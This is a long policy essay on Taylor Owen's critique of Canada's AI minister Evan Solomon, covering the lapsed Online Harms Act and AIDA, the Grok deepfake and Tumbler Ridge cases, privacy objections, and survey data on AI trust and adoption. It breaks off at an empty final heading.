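# Taylor Owen on Canada's AI Ministry under Evan Solomon

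## Canada's first AI minister and Owen's first response

Taylor Owen is a professor at McGill University in Montreal who studies technology and democracy and has advised the Canadian government on online harms. Evan Solomon is a former television journalist who became Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation on 13 May 2025. Solomon argues that earlier governments worried too much about AI and did too little with it. Owen argues that the federal government had already drafted much of the law it needs to make consumer technology safer, but turned its attention elsewhere under the new ministry. Their disagreement continued into 2026, when the government tabled a new privacy bill and an online safety bill that covers AI chatbots, but no general AI law.

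### A minister for AI

Owen teaches at McGill's Max Bell School of Public Policy and is the founding director of the university's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. He also hosts *Machines Like Us*, a fortnightly podcast about AI and the people building it or trying to restrain it. According to the Government of Canada's *The Honourable Evan Solomon* (2025), Solomon spent two decades as a broadcaster, including as host of the political programmes *Power & Politics* on CBC and *Power Play* on CTV, and was then publisher of GZERO Media, which covers global affairs. Owen had also presented short videos for GZERO's series on AI.

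Solomon was first elected to Parliament, for Toronto Centre, on 28 April 2025. Two weeks later Prime Minister Mark Carney made him Canada's first AI minister. His responsibilities were unclear from the start. Tuck (2025) pointed out in *We have not kept pace* that most of his likely duties had belonged to the industry minister. Carney had just given that job to Mélanie Joly, a cabinet veteran. The former heritage ministry handled copyright and online content, and either of two other ministers could have been responsible for the government's own use of AI.

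The government was already leaning towards adoption (getting businesses, public bodies and individuals to use AI) before Solomon had given a speech. The Liberal platform promised data centres, a tax credit for small firms that take up AI, and money to commercialise Canadian research. The Canadian Press noted in *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025) that the campaign had said little about regulating AI, apart from a promise to criminalise distributing sexual deepfakes without consent. Carney then told ministers in his mandate letter to boost productivity by deploying AI at scale. Criticism that Ottawa had shifted its focus from safety to adoption therefore applies to Carney's government at least as much as to Solomon, a rookie minister.

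### The bills that had already died

Canada's two relevant safety bills died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and prorogued Parliament, which ends the session and with it every government bill that has not passed. (Some press accounts mistakenly blame the election call in March.) Solomon's office was created four months after the bills died, so he and his colleagues had to decide whether to bring them back, and in what form.

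The Online Harms Act, Bill C-63, was a second attempt. In 2021 the heritage department proposed making social media companies remove content within 24 hours of a complaint, and experts warned that companies would also delete lawful speech. The government then set up an advisory group, moved the file to the justice department and started again, according to *Who's responsible for online harms?* (Stephanie Taylor, 2025). Justice minister Arif Virani introduced C-63 in early 2024.

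In a GZERO video a week after Virani tabled the new bill, Owen explained that it would instead require platforms such as Instagram or TikTok to minimise the risk that users meet seven kinds of harmful content, including self-harm material directed at children and posts that incite violence. The obligation applied to the product, especially the algorithms that choose what to amplify and for whom, so a company did not have to catch every bad post. Under this "duty to act responsibly", a service had to assess the risks its product posed to users and take adequate steps to reduce them. The bill also included a duty to protect children, transparency rules and an independent regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. It kept the 24-hour takedown requirement in a much narrower form. According to Karadeglija (2025), in *Liberals taking ‘fresh’ look at online harms bill, justice minister says*, the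 requirement applied only to content that sexually victimises a child or revictimises a survivor, and to intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes.

C-63 slowed down mostly because of provisions other than its platform duties. The government had also included stiffer sentences for hate-related offences and a revived section of the Canadian Human Rights Act that would let people file complaints about hate speech. Civil liberties groups and parliamentarians objected to those parts. Virani defended the combination for months and agreed to split the bill only in December 2024, a few weeks before prorogation. Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor who sat on the government's advisory group, told Stephanie Taylor that the combination had been a mistake and that the split came too late. Parliament never settled the debate over the platform duties.

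The better known of Bill C-27's two main parts was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the government first proposed in June 2022. Firms that developed or deployed "high-impact" AI systems would have had to identify and mitigate the systems' risks. They would also have had to meet record-keeping, transparency and monitoring requirements, which The Logic described when Solomon later explained why a voluntary code would stay in place. The first draft lacked much detail. The government later added more and tried to include rules for generative AI, which produces text or images.

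AIDA had little support. Businesses called it vague and bad for innovation, multinational tech companies said it was out of step with other large markets, and digital rights groups wanted stronger enforcement and said the government had written it without them. The public records on C-27 support that last complaint. Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, went through them and counted consultations with 216 businesses and industry groups, 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups, which makes about 85 per cent industry. The count appears in BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*.

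The other part of C-27, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced the 2000 federal privacy law for the private sector and let the Privacy Commissioner issue binding orders backed by large fines. The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was still asking for strong enforcement in October 2025, and called it "low-hanging fruit".

Owen regretted the loss of some of these bills more than others. In the 2024 video, he doubted that governments should begin with broad AI legislation and suggested they start with harms they already understood, by regulating the social media platforms that spread them. His later plan for the government, *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, bases most of its recommendations on amended versions of the Online Harms Act and the CPPA. When he says that Canada abandoned its safety work, he probably means a bill other than AIDA, the one with "Artificial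 Intelligence" in its name.

### Who was supposed to bring them back

It was unclear which minister would handle online harms. When reporters asked Steven Guilbeault, who was back in charge of the old heritage ministry, on 10 June 2025, he called it a good question and said that conversations were under way. Asked the same day whether the file would be his, Solomon said it was "up for debate", then added, "But probably yeah." At the end of the month justice minister Sean Fraser promised a fresh look at the legislation over the summer. Karadeglija reported that Fraser had not decided whether to rewrite C-63 or reintroduce it unchanged, or whether to use one bill or two. The lead minister had not been settled either. The Canadian Press' *Government to bring forward online harms bill, AI minister says* (2026) reports that Solomon announced in January that Marc Miller, by then culture minister,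 would bring the bill.

AIDA's case is simpler because AI was clearly Solomon's responsibility. On 10 June, he said that C-27 was "not gone" but that the government would have to re-examine it. Two weeks later, he told a reporter that AIDA would not return wholesale, though parts of it might, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Liberals won’t reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues*. Solomon can therefore fairly be said to have declined to revive AIDA from 23 June 2025. For C-63, it is only clear that the cabinet had not made a minister responsible for it.

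### What Solomon said, and why

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June in Ottawa, at a conference of the think tank Canada 2020. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", a phrase critics have quoted ever since, and towards the economic benefits of AI. He named four priorities.

The first priority was scale, which meant helping Canadian AI companies grow. Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025) quotes him on using government as industrial policy "to champion our champions", with the Toronto firm Cohere as the example. The tools included public money and government contracts. Having the government as a customer makes it easier for a startup to attract investors. The second priority was adoption. He said large companies were already using AI but small and medium-sized ones were not, so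 he floated tax credits and flow-through shares, which pass a company's tax deductions on to its investors. He also wanted government to use more AI, for instance to shorten phone waits at the Canada Revenue Agency. The third priority was trust, which he discussed almost entirely in terms of privacy and data protection. The fourth was sovereignty, which meant computing infrastructure in Canada. The previous government had already committed $2 billion to this.

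His reasons for going slowly on regulation were partly about other countries. International constraints on AI had not worked, he said, because there were too many "leakages", and neither the United States nor China wanted any. A set of rules that only Canada followed would be a "waste of time". He mocked the idea of going into "a little black box", consulting 5,000 people and emerging with a Canadian solution. (By October, some 6,500 people had filled in his department's consultation form. That one was about the national AI strategy, and his objection had been to consulting one's way into a uniquely Canadian law.)

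He also gave an economic reason, claiming that AI adoption could raise gross domestic product by up to eight per cent and that laws constraining innovation risked a "terrible productivity loss". BetaKit reported this figure alongside a National Bureau of Economic Research study of 7,000 workplaces, which found only limited productivity gains from chatbots. Solomon gave another reason that summer in Toronto Life's *I was such a nerd*, suggesting that the last government had perhaps been too intent on drafting a perfect regulatory structure when no such thing exists.

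None of this amounts to opposing regulation, as Solomon repeatedly said. *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported from the speech that the government would not "abandon regulation". New rules would come in steps, starting with privacy and data. In Paris the same week, he said that he feared AI development "without any ethics and values", and at a Toronto event on 23 June he ruled out a "Wild West". By October he was saying that regulation should be "light, tight, right" and that he did not want policy that would "choke off" innovators. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws* reported this in its coverage of a Montreal conference where he spoke, which Owen's centre had organised. On this view, too much regulation drives away companies and capital. Solomon later complained that people had seized on the word "light".

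The argument against Canada regulating alone is a decent one against AIDA, at least against a version stricter than anything Canada's trading partners had, but it is much weaker against C-63. Owen had told his GZERO audience that C-63 was similar to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which was already in operation, so Canada would have been joining other regulators. The bill's duties would have applied to services with users in Canada, whatever the American or Chinese governments thought about constraining AI development. Solomon did not address this in June. He was talking about AI regulation, and whether online harms were part of his job was under debate that same day.

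### Owen's response in September

Owen responded in the autumn. His podcast, *Machines Like Us*, was between seasons from late April until 23 September 2025, and the only media appearance McGill lists for him that summer was about Gander, a Canadian social media app. On 26 September he discussed the new ministry and criticised Solomon's priorities in an interview on *Uncommons*, the podcast of the Liberal MP Nathaniel Erskine-Smith. The same day, the government appointed him to Solomon's AI Strategy Task Force. His brief was safe AI systems and public confidence in them, according to McGill University's *Taylor Owen Appointed to Government of Canada AI Strategy Task Force* (2025).

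Owen said he had some hope at first, because a minister for AI and digital innovation might have coordinated digital policy across departments. He thought Canada badly needed this because AIDA and the online harms bill, C-63, had conflicted. AIDA came from the industry department and C-63 from heritage by way of justice, but the ranking algorithms at the centre of C-63 are AI systems, as Owen had pointed out in 2024. Separate departments were therefore writing rules for overlapping technology, which could explain the conflict.

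Others had the same worry in May. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who holds a research chair in technology and society at the University of Ottawa, told The Canadian Press that Canada had no coherent digital policy because digital files were scattered among departments. He said he would hold off celebrating until he knew who was in charge of what. The files were still scattered after the new office was created, at least judging by who carried which bill. By January 2026, Miller had online harms and Solomon had privacy, while some of the deepfake provisions were in a separate justice bill. Using three bills does not prove the policy was incoherent, however. C-63 had failed partly because it put too much into one bill, and Laidlaw advised in June that the platform rules be kept apart from any changes to criminal law.

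Owen was also frustrated. He said the conversation had moved on to adoption and skipped five years of work. That length of time fits the work on online harms better than AIDA, which was barely three years old at the time of the June speech. Laidlaw, who had done some of that work, also saw no need for another round of consultations, but she wanted the government to reconsider which harms the law should cover, including those people cause using AI.

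Owen's complaint holds up well as a description of what the minister talked about. Of Solomon's four priorities, scale and adoption were economic, sovereignty was largely about infrastructure, and trust had come to mean only privacy and data. Ankesh Chandaria, who runs the AI Safety Foundation, made a gentler version of the point in Policy Options, calling the four priorities a solid foundation but arguing that trust has to cover how AI systems work and how they affect people. The complaint would go too far if it meant that Ottawa had decided against an online safety law by September 2025. Fraser was reviewing the bill, and ministers kept promising that something would come. Owen's case depends more on the consequences of the delay, and on the harms he thinks the missing law would have reduced.

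Owen's position fell between those of two other well-known academics. Michael Geist, who holds a research chair in internet law at the University of Ottawa, had welcomed Solomon's appointment, but in *Solomon’s Choice* he called the office "full of symbolism but operationally murky" and complained that too many people were involved. Owen had a similar view of coordination but a very different one of regulation, since Geist thought the Trudeau government's AI legislation ill-considered and out of step with the rest of the world. Ron Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, wanted more regulation of AI and accused Solomon of "naively championing" a technology that has made disinformation and cybercrime cheap. Citizen Lab's *Canada’s New Minister of AI Must Not Be Naive to Its Harms* (2025) summarises his argument. Industry mostly approved. An investment director at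 Scale AI, the federally funded AI cluster, said the shift from regulation to adoption was exactly what the sector had needed. Benjamin Bergen of the Council of Canadian Innovators also welcomed it, provided that Canadians ended up owning the technology and not merely using it. Mike Murchison, the chief executive of Ada, whose customer-service software Solomon had held up as a model for government, agreed that Canada was too averse to risk but also wanted Ottawa to bring back Bill C-27.

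## What Owen says Canada loses without an online safety law

Owen's complaint that Ottawa skipped years of work matters only if the work would have done some good. His case that it would goes roughly like this:

1. Technology companies do not govern themselves well enough.
2. If the law made them assess the risks of their products, reduce those risks and disclose what they had done, dangerous design choices would come to light earlier.
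3. The rules Canada drafted for social media would also fit AI chatbots, with some changes.
4. Each year without such a law therefore has a cost, in harms that a regulator could have reduced.

Owen has plenty of evidence that companies make bad safety decisions on their own, but it is much harder to show that a Canadian regulator would have changed the outcome. C-63 as drafted would not have applied in two of his three main cases.

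### How the duty would work

One of Owen's examples is an Instagram feature that let adults contact teenagers. Without an online safety law, Instagram's owner, Meta, can assess the feature's risks privately or not at all. Under a duty to act responsibly, Meta would have to consider who might misuse the feature, take steps to address that risk, such as stopping strangers from messaging minors, and report its findings and actions to a regulator. The regulator could then decide that Meta had not done enough.

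According to the Library of Parliament's summary, C-63 would have required each regulated service to publish a digital safety plan and send a copy to the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would have included a risk assessment and described the measures the company had taken, whether they worked, and the resources devoted to them. The Commission would have judged the measures partly by the company's size and means. It could have summoned witnesses, demanded documents and ordered compliance, with penalties of up to $10 million or 6 per cent of global revenue, whichever was greater. Accredited researchers could have applied for access to a company's data.

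Owen explains the duty of care by comparing these products to a bookshelf. A furniture maker has to sell a reasonably safe shelf, but nobody expects it to check what its customers read. If the shelf tips over onto a child, the fault is in the shelf, whatever books were on it. The comparison makes the duty look like ordinary consumer protection rather than censorship. It works well for things like autoplay or contact settings, but less well for hate or incitement, because a regulator cannot decide that a feed is dangerous without some view of which posts are dangerous.

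C-63 might not have covered the Instagram feature. The bill exempted private messaging, so its duties would not have applied if "contact" meant direct messages. It could more easily have covered a tool that suggested teenagers' accounts to adults, through its separate duty to protect children. But that duty required only the design features that later regulations would list, and nobody had written those regulations.

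### Why only two kinds of content get a deadline

Owen would keep C-63's 24-hour removal rule limited to child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. For hate speech, he would rely on the general duty to reduce risk. The distinction makes sense because companies can usually recognise the first two kinds of content quickly, people keep copying them while they stay up, and removing them takes down very little lawful speech. Whether a post is hate speech often depends on context, so a deadline there would bring back the problem that experts saw in the 2021 proposal.

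Europe had already tried the broader rule. From 2017, Germany required platforms with more than two million users to remove "manifestly illegal" posts, including hate speech, within 24 hours. France adopted a similar approach in 2020, but its Constitutional Council immediately struck the law down, largely because of the takedown obligations. C-63's narrower rule also let whoever posted the image ask the company to review the decision, and then to reconsider it once more.

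### The election scams

During the 2025 election campaign, Facebook ran ads that looked like CBC or CTV news items and led to fake investment platforms. In *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025) identified seven deepfake videos of Mark Carney promoting the schemes, which typically asked for about $350 to start. DFRLab's *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* (2025) describes a fake interview in which Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre endorsed a fraudulent scheme called "Quantum AI". It also describes fake images of party leaders wounded or under arrest. In a survey of 2,656 Canadians, 24 per cent said they had seen a post or page imitating a news outlet in the past month, and most of them spotted the fake immediately. Lavigne's team had no evidence that the ads would affect the election result.

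Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, had found 83 of these pages by the last week of the campaign, and Meta had taken down about half. But the scammers reposted the same Carney videos with slight changes, such as a zoom or a black border, and most avoided Meta's identity check for political advertisers by not declaring their ads political. Meta could have done more with little effort. In less than an hour, the researchers wrote a script around a small off-the-shelf AI model that picked out the political ads in 90 screenshots with only three misses.

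That is good evidence about self-governance, but it doesn't support C-63 well, because the seven kinds of harmful content in the Government of Canada's *Proposed Bill to address Online Harms* do not include fraud. Ads showing a fake Carney selling cryptocurrency are not hateful, violent or intimate, so Parliament would have had to add another category to cover them.

### Grok

Of the three cases, Grok best supports Owen's argument. It is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, xAI added a button that let X users edit images, including other users' photos, and some found that innocuous-looking prompts could produce sexualised pictures of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about three million such images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children.

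C-63 would have covered many of Grok's sexual deepfakes, because X is a social media service and Grok's account posted many of the images in public threads there. The bill would have required platforms to take down sexual deepfakes within 24 hours. It would not have covered Grok's separate app. In 2024, Owen thought it was enough to regulate the distribution of intimate deepfakes without also regulating their creation. With Grok, one corporate group ran both the image generator and the platform where the images spread, which helps explain why he later wanted the bill to cover chatbots.

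In a February 2026 memo to two ministers, Owen and his colleague Helen Hayes wrote that the scandal had exposed "the absence of any Canadian enforcement mechanism". That overstates the problem, because Canada did have a mechanism, though a weak one. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026) shows that Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne had announced an investigation on 15 January. In June he found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by using people's images this way without valid consent. He recommended that they suspend the image tool until they could prove their safeguards worked. They declined, but agreed to independent audits and quarterly reports. His office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) notes that current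 law gives him no power to issue orders, so he could not force them to comply.

The findings complicate Owen's faith in risk assessments, because both companies had done them. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), X had assessed an older image model and updated the document only in March 2026, after the scandal. xAI had noted that people might use its model for sexual exploitation, but rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. It never separately assessed the account that published its pictures to everyone in a thread. A duty to write an assessment would have changed little here, but a knowledgeable outsider reading it and objecting might have helped. C-63 would have provided such a reader, though not a veto before launch.

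### Tumbler Ridge and the February memo

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining community in British Columbia, and then died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. About a dozen employees debated whether to act, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by The Standard. OpenAI reported users to police only when it saw an "imminent and credible" risk of serious physical harm (1News, 2026), and it decided that this case did not meet that threshold. It banned the account but did not call the police. *OpenAI bows to Canadian pressure over Tumbler Ridge shooting failures* (2026) reports that the shooter then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released the shooter's name.

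Solomon summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa to explain themselves. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a 24 February memo to Solomon and culture minister Marc Miller, Owen and Hayes (2026) called that the right instinct but said it should not have been necessary. With an online safety regulator that covered chatbots, they argued, the government "would already know" how companies flag dangerous conversations, when they escalate them, how they refer cases across borders and whether these practices are adequate. Companies would have had to disclose this information, assess risks such as violence, self-harm and the exploitation of minors, publish plans for reducing them, and face penalties for failing to comply.

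Owen and Hayes did not want the law to centre on reporting users to the police, the obvious response to the shooting. Mandatory reporting would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that Owen and Hayes thought was hard to reconcile with the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It would also do nothing until harm was already close, and it would not change the product's design. OpenAI had defended its caution by saying that over-enforcement could hurt young people, for instance if police arrived unannounced at their door. Owen and Hayes found that worry "not entirely unreasonable", but they objected that a company in San Francisco had settled the trade-off by itself.

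They do support some reporting duties. In the memo, they also call for Part 4 of C-63, which would have updated an existing law requiring internet services to report child sexual abuse material. An opinion piece in The Tyee (2026) took a similar view of the shooting, calling the core problem a "governance vacuum". Its author described OpenAI's promise to refer more cases to police as the same unaccountable system "with a faster trigger".

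### Fitting the model to chatbots

The memo treats chatbots as posing many of the same risks as social media. By June, *Four things to watch out for in the Digital Safety Act* (Owen, 2026) took a more careful position. It argues that social media mostly does harm by distributing harmful posts to people who should not see them, while a chatbot generates the harmful material itself, in a private exchange that can feel intimate. Owen therefore wants the same legal duty for both but different obligations under it. A social media company would report what it removed and how it tuned its recommendations. A chatbot company would report what it tested its model for before release, how often the model failed, and what it did when a conversation turned to suicide or violence. He would apply this only to products the public uses, not to research or model development.

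Age-appropriate design shows the difference most clearly. It means designing a product for the age of its likely users instead of relying on moderators to deal with problems afterwards. On a social feed, Owen would switch off autoplay, infinite scroll and streaks (rewards for coming back every day) for minors. For a chatbot, the questions are whether it simulates romance with a child, how much it remembers between sessions, and whether it stops and points to help when a young user seems distressed. *Chatbots and Canada's AI Governance Gap* (Hayes and Linley-Mota, 2026) adds controls over how strongly a chatbot mirrors a user's emotions. It draws on a deliberation with Canadians aged 17 to 23, who worried about harmful content, becoming dependent on chatbots, and the effects on their thinking.

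This seems right to me as far as design goes.

It is less relevant to Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's systems did detect the conversations and the dispute is about what the company did next.

### Would a regulator have known, and would it have helped?

C-63 would not have given the government any information about ChatGPT, because it covered services whose main purpose was to let users communicate with one another. Owen calls the omission of chatbots the biggest gap in the bill. The memo's claim about what the government "would already know" therefore depends on a law that nobody had tabled in 2024.

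Timing also complicates Owen's argument. He wrote in June 2026 that a Canadian regulator might be "two or three years from functioning". By that estimate, Parliament would have had to pass the law between mid-2022 and mid-2023 for a regulator to be working in June 2025, when OpenAI flagged the account. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, in November 2022. If Parliament had passed C-63 just before the bill died, the regulator would have started functioning around the end of 2026 at the earliest. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *The Online Harms Act* (2024) estimated that the new bodies would need 330 staff at full capacity and $201 million over five years, so setting them up would have taken time. Britain passed its law in October 2023 but, according to the memo, has had it in force only since 2025. Even then, Hayes and Linley-Mota note, its regulator Ofcom was looking for ways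 to close gaps in the coverage of chatbots.

Even if the regulator had existed and had known OpenAI's threshold, it might have found "imminent and credible" a sensible standard. If it had pushed for a lower one, preventing the attack would still have required OpenAI to refer this particular user and the police to act effectively on a report months beforehand. OpenAI said after meeting ministers that it would have reported the messages under its new protocols, which is some evidence that a lower threshold would have led to a referral. Nobody knows whether the police would have acted effectively on it. OpenAI changed its protocols under political pressure, without any new law, but that pressure came only after eight deaths.

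None of this refutes Owen's claim that delay is harmful. But it does mean that most of the harm would come in future incidents, since a regulator takes years to build and is worth starting before anyone needs it. Tumbler Ridge illustrates well what Canadian officials did not know, but it is weak evidence that a law would have saved anyone there.

### Is Canada the last in the G7?

Owen and Hayes also wrote that Canada was the only G7 country with no digital safety regulator or online harms law. The comparison holds for most of the group. Britain has Ofcom, which opened a formal investigation into X over Grok. France, Germany and Italy fall under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Japan brought in transparency and content removal obligations for platforms in 2025.

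The United States is the exception, with no federal online safety regulator. A federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The memo acknowledges that federal regulation there has stalled, and points to the states instead. California now requires companion chatbots to have safety protocols and to refer minors in crisis to help, and Texas has banned AI systems that encourage self-harm or violence. In June Owen compared Canada with Britain, the EU, Australia and Ireland, which is a fairer way to make the point.

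### Geist's objection

Michael Geist, the internet law professor, thought that adding chatbots to this law would damage it. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) points out that C-63 was meant for posts that could spread to a large audience, and a ChatGPT prompt has no audience. Section 6 exempted private messages. Section 7 did not require services to search proactively for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse material. The justice department had cited both safeguards in arguing that the bill complied with the Charter. Both reflected the backlash against the government's 2021 proposal, which included reporting some content to police.

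Geist argues that a company would have to analyse everyone's private conversations to find the next dangerous one, so both safeguards would have to be removed. He sees little difference between typing something into a chatbot and typing it into a search box, a text or an email. He would prefer a separate law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

His argument applies most strongly to a duty to report to police, and Owen and Hayes also reject a law built around that duty. His transparency law closely resembles the first item on their list. He disagrees with them over whether the law should stop at disclosure or also make companies reduce risks, under a regulator that judges the results. Much of what Owen wants would not require anyone to read users' chats. A company can test a model before release, or stop it from simulating romance with minors,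 without a new monitoring programme. Handling credible threats of violence is different, because someone or something has to look for them.

Owen responds to privacy concerns by saying that companies already monitor users. "It's already happening, in the absence of regulation, anyway," he told Osman (2026), in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, adding that the public does not know who uses the information or on what terms. OpenAI's own flags show that he is right. But this is an argument for disclosure, which Geist also supports, and it does not address the possibility that a law would increase monitoring. If a regulator can punish a company for missing a threat, the company's safest course is to scan and report more, even if the law doesn't require it.

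Emily Laidlaw, who supports covering chatbots, told Osman that the government would have to define any threshold for reporting very narrowly. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, doubted that legislation would help, arguing that governments that can demand personal information always find another reason to want it. The Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner had proposed a bill that would cover AI platforms but have a judge decide when anyone could access personal information.

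Owen's proposal in June partly addressed these concerns. Companies would tell the regulator when their systems had flagged something, what thresholds they used and when they had decided not to act, but would not hand over the conversations. This limits what the state sees, but it also means the regulator would have to judge a decision like OpenAI's without reading the messages behind it. Owen says it is still an open question what a useful report would look like, and he would give the regulator the powers and let it work out the details. The worry about incentives returned after the government tabled its own bill, C-34, which would make chatbot companies disclose any criteria they have for going to the police. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicted that companies would take this as encouragement to report more.

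## Whether regulation helps AI adoption and digital sovereignty

Solomon wanted Canadians to use more AI and Canada to control more of the technology it relies on. Owen shares both goals but argues that Canada will achieve neither without the kind of law the ministry had put off. There is little evidence that adoption depends on such a law. Owen's case on sovereignty is stronger, although acting on it risks American retaliation.

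### Trust as a reason for law

Owen argues that people use what they trust, and that Canadians do not trust AI. In his report to the AI Strategy Task Force, he attributes this distrust to incentives. Companies design and release AI systems to suit their business, and voters have almost no say. Engineers might make the systems safer, but the public may not believe them, so trust has to come from institutions that can hold irresponsible companies to account. Without that trust, he writes, the government's plans for innovation and adoption are "fraught with risk".

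Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* (2025) that, thanks to legal rules, diners don't have to inspect a restaurant's kitchen to know that the food is safe. She thinks AI needs similar legal support if businesses are to rely on it.

For evidence that Canadians distrust AI, Owen's report cites surveys by the accounting firm KPMG, the telecom company Telus, the pollster Leger, the federal Privacy Commissioner and the Canadian Digital Media Research Network, which tracks online information.

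| Survey (all 2025) | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG | The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | 32% |
| KPMG | They trust AI systems | 46% |
| Telus | AI poses serious risks that society is not ready for | 70% |
| Telus | They trust AI to operate independently | 1% |
| Telus | They support stronger governance of AI | 88% |
| Leger | They fear AI will spread false information during elections | 78% |
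| Leger | They are concerned about their children using AI chatbots | 70% |
| Leger | They want government oversight to keep AI ethical and safe | 85% |
| Privacy Commissioner | They worry about their privacy | 89% |
| Research Network | They are concerned about misleading AI-generated content | 80% |
| Research Network | There should be penalties for AI-generated disinformation | 80% |

KPMG's study covered many countries, and the 46 per cent figure may be for all of them. Canada ranked among the lowest, so Canadians' trust could be lower. As Owen words it, the Privacy Commissioner's 89 per cent figure is about privacy in general, and some respondents may have been thinking of advertisers or data breaches.

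The surveys show that Canadians are uneasy about AI and want rules for it. In a later poll on online safety by McGill's Media Ecosystem Observatory, 84 per cent supported rules about how companies design their products, according to McGill University's *Taylor Owen on Canada's Conditional Approach to Online Safety* (2026). In a democracy, that support is a reason to pass a law, whether or not the law increases adoption. But people can want rules for chatbots and still use them every day, and none of the figures in Owen's report measure how many Canadians would use AI more if Parliament passed such a law.

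### What businesses did without a law

In spring 2024, 6.1 per cent of Canadian businesses said they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous year. That share rose to 12.2 per cent in spring 2025 and 19.2 per cent in spring 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). So business use tripled over two years in which AIDA and C-63 died and no new AI law replaced them. The list of opinions in Owen's own report includes both that adoption is moving at a "historically unprecedented rate" and that trust will stay low without oversight.

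These figures rule out the simplest version of Owen's argument, in which distrust keeps AI from spreading. Owen could still be right, because adoption might have grown even faster with a good law.

The reasons businesses give for not using AI don't help Owen's case much either. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) found that in summer 2025 two-thirds of businesses had no plans to use AI in the next year. Of those, 78.1 per cent said it was not relevant to what they sold, 11.3 per cent said they knew too little about what it could do, and 8.1 per cent had concerns about privacy or security. Only 2.2 per cent said that laws and regulations prevented or restricted their use of AI. This is awkward for Solomon too, since it suggests that regulation was holding back very few firms. But Canada had no general AI law at the time,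 so the figures are little evidence of what a strict one would do.

The 2026 survey supports Owen's argument somewhat more. Businesses cited cybersecurity or privacy concerns most often as a limit on their use of AI (13.4 per cent), ahead of cost (10.6 per cent). The question was new, so these figures aren't comparable with those from 2025. The overall average hides much higher rates of concern in some of the places where AI is most useful or most sensitive: 30.9 per cent of businesses in information and cultural industries, 26.4 per cent in health care and social assistance, and 30 per cent of businesses with at least 100 employees.

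However, businesses in the same two industries were also the most likely to name regulatory concerns as a barrier, at 21.9 and 17.6 per cent. A clinic might hold back because it doesn't trust an AI vendor with patient records, or because it can't tell whether the law allows it to share them. A clear privacy law could help with both problems, but a vague one would add to the legal uncertainty.

Businesses and parents also worry about different things. Privacy law can address a company's fear of leaking customer data, and Solomon had said he would start with privacy. Parents' worries about what a chatbot tells their child are closer to the concerns behind the Online Harms Act. It is hard to see how a duty to protect children on social media would persuade a manufacturer to buy forecasting software. The adoption argument therefore supports the CPPA more than it supports the online safety law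 that Owen spends most of his time on.

Solomon had said that large firms were using AI while small and medium-sized ones were not, but by 2026 the gap was fairly modest. Among businesses with one to four employees, 19.9 per cent used AI, compared with 27.8 per cent of those with 100 or more. In BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026), he defended promoting AI by comparing it to rural broadband, public broadcasting and giving every schoolchild a pencil. In those cases people lacked access to something they could plainly use, whereas two in five businesses say AI is not relevant to them. Some of them are probably wrong, but neither subsidies nor regulation will do much to change that until someone shows them a use for AI.

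### The cost of building trust

Hadfield supports regulation as a way to speed up adoption, but would not necessarily support Owen's version. Risk assessments are central to the duty to act responsibly, and she warns that "layering on lots of process and impact assessments" could raise the cost of building and using AI without making it much safer. She instead proposes a market of private regulators, an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable and license firms to check that AI companies stay within that limit. Those firms would compete on cost, and businesses that bought their services could get some legal protection. She also expects insurance to make companies more willing to use AI, citing Armilla AI, a Toronto startup that sells cover together with a risk assessment.

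This is also an argument rather than a measurement. To find out whether regulation changes adoption, someone would have to compare similar firms under different rules, before and after the rules changed. Canada would be a reasonable place to try, because Quebec's privacy law for businesses is stricter than the federal one.

Owen can defend the more modest claim that adoption is fragile without public confidence. People may use a chatbot because their employer requires it or because it came with their phone, then turn against it after a scandal. An independent regulator could plausibly make such a backlash less likely, but the Grok scandal shows how hard this is to predict. A regulator that does its job will also publicize problems with products, and some people will sensibly stop using them.

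### Data centres or rules

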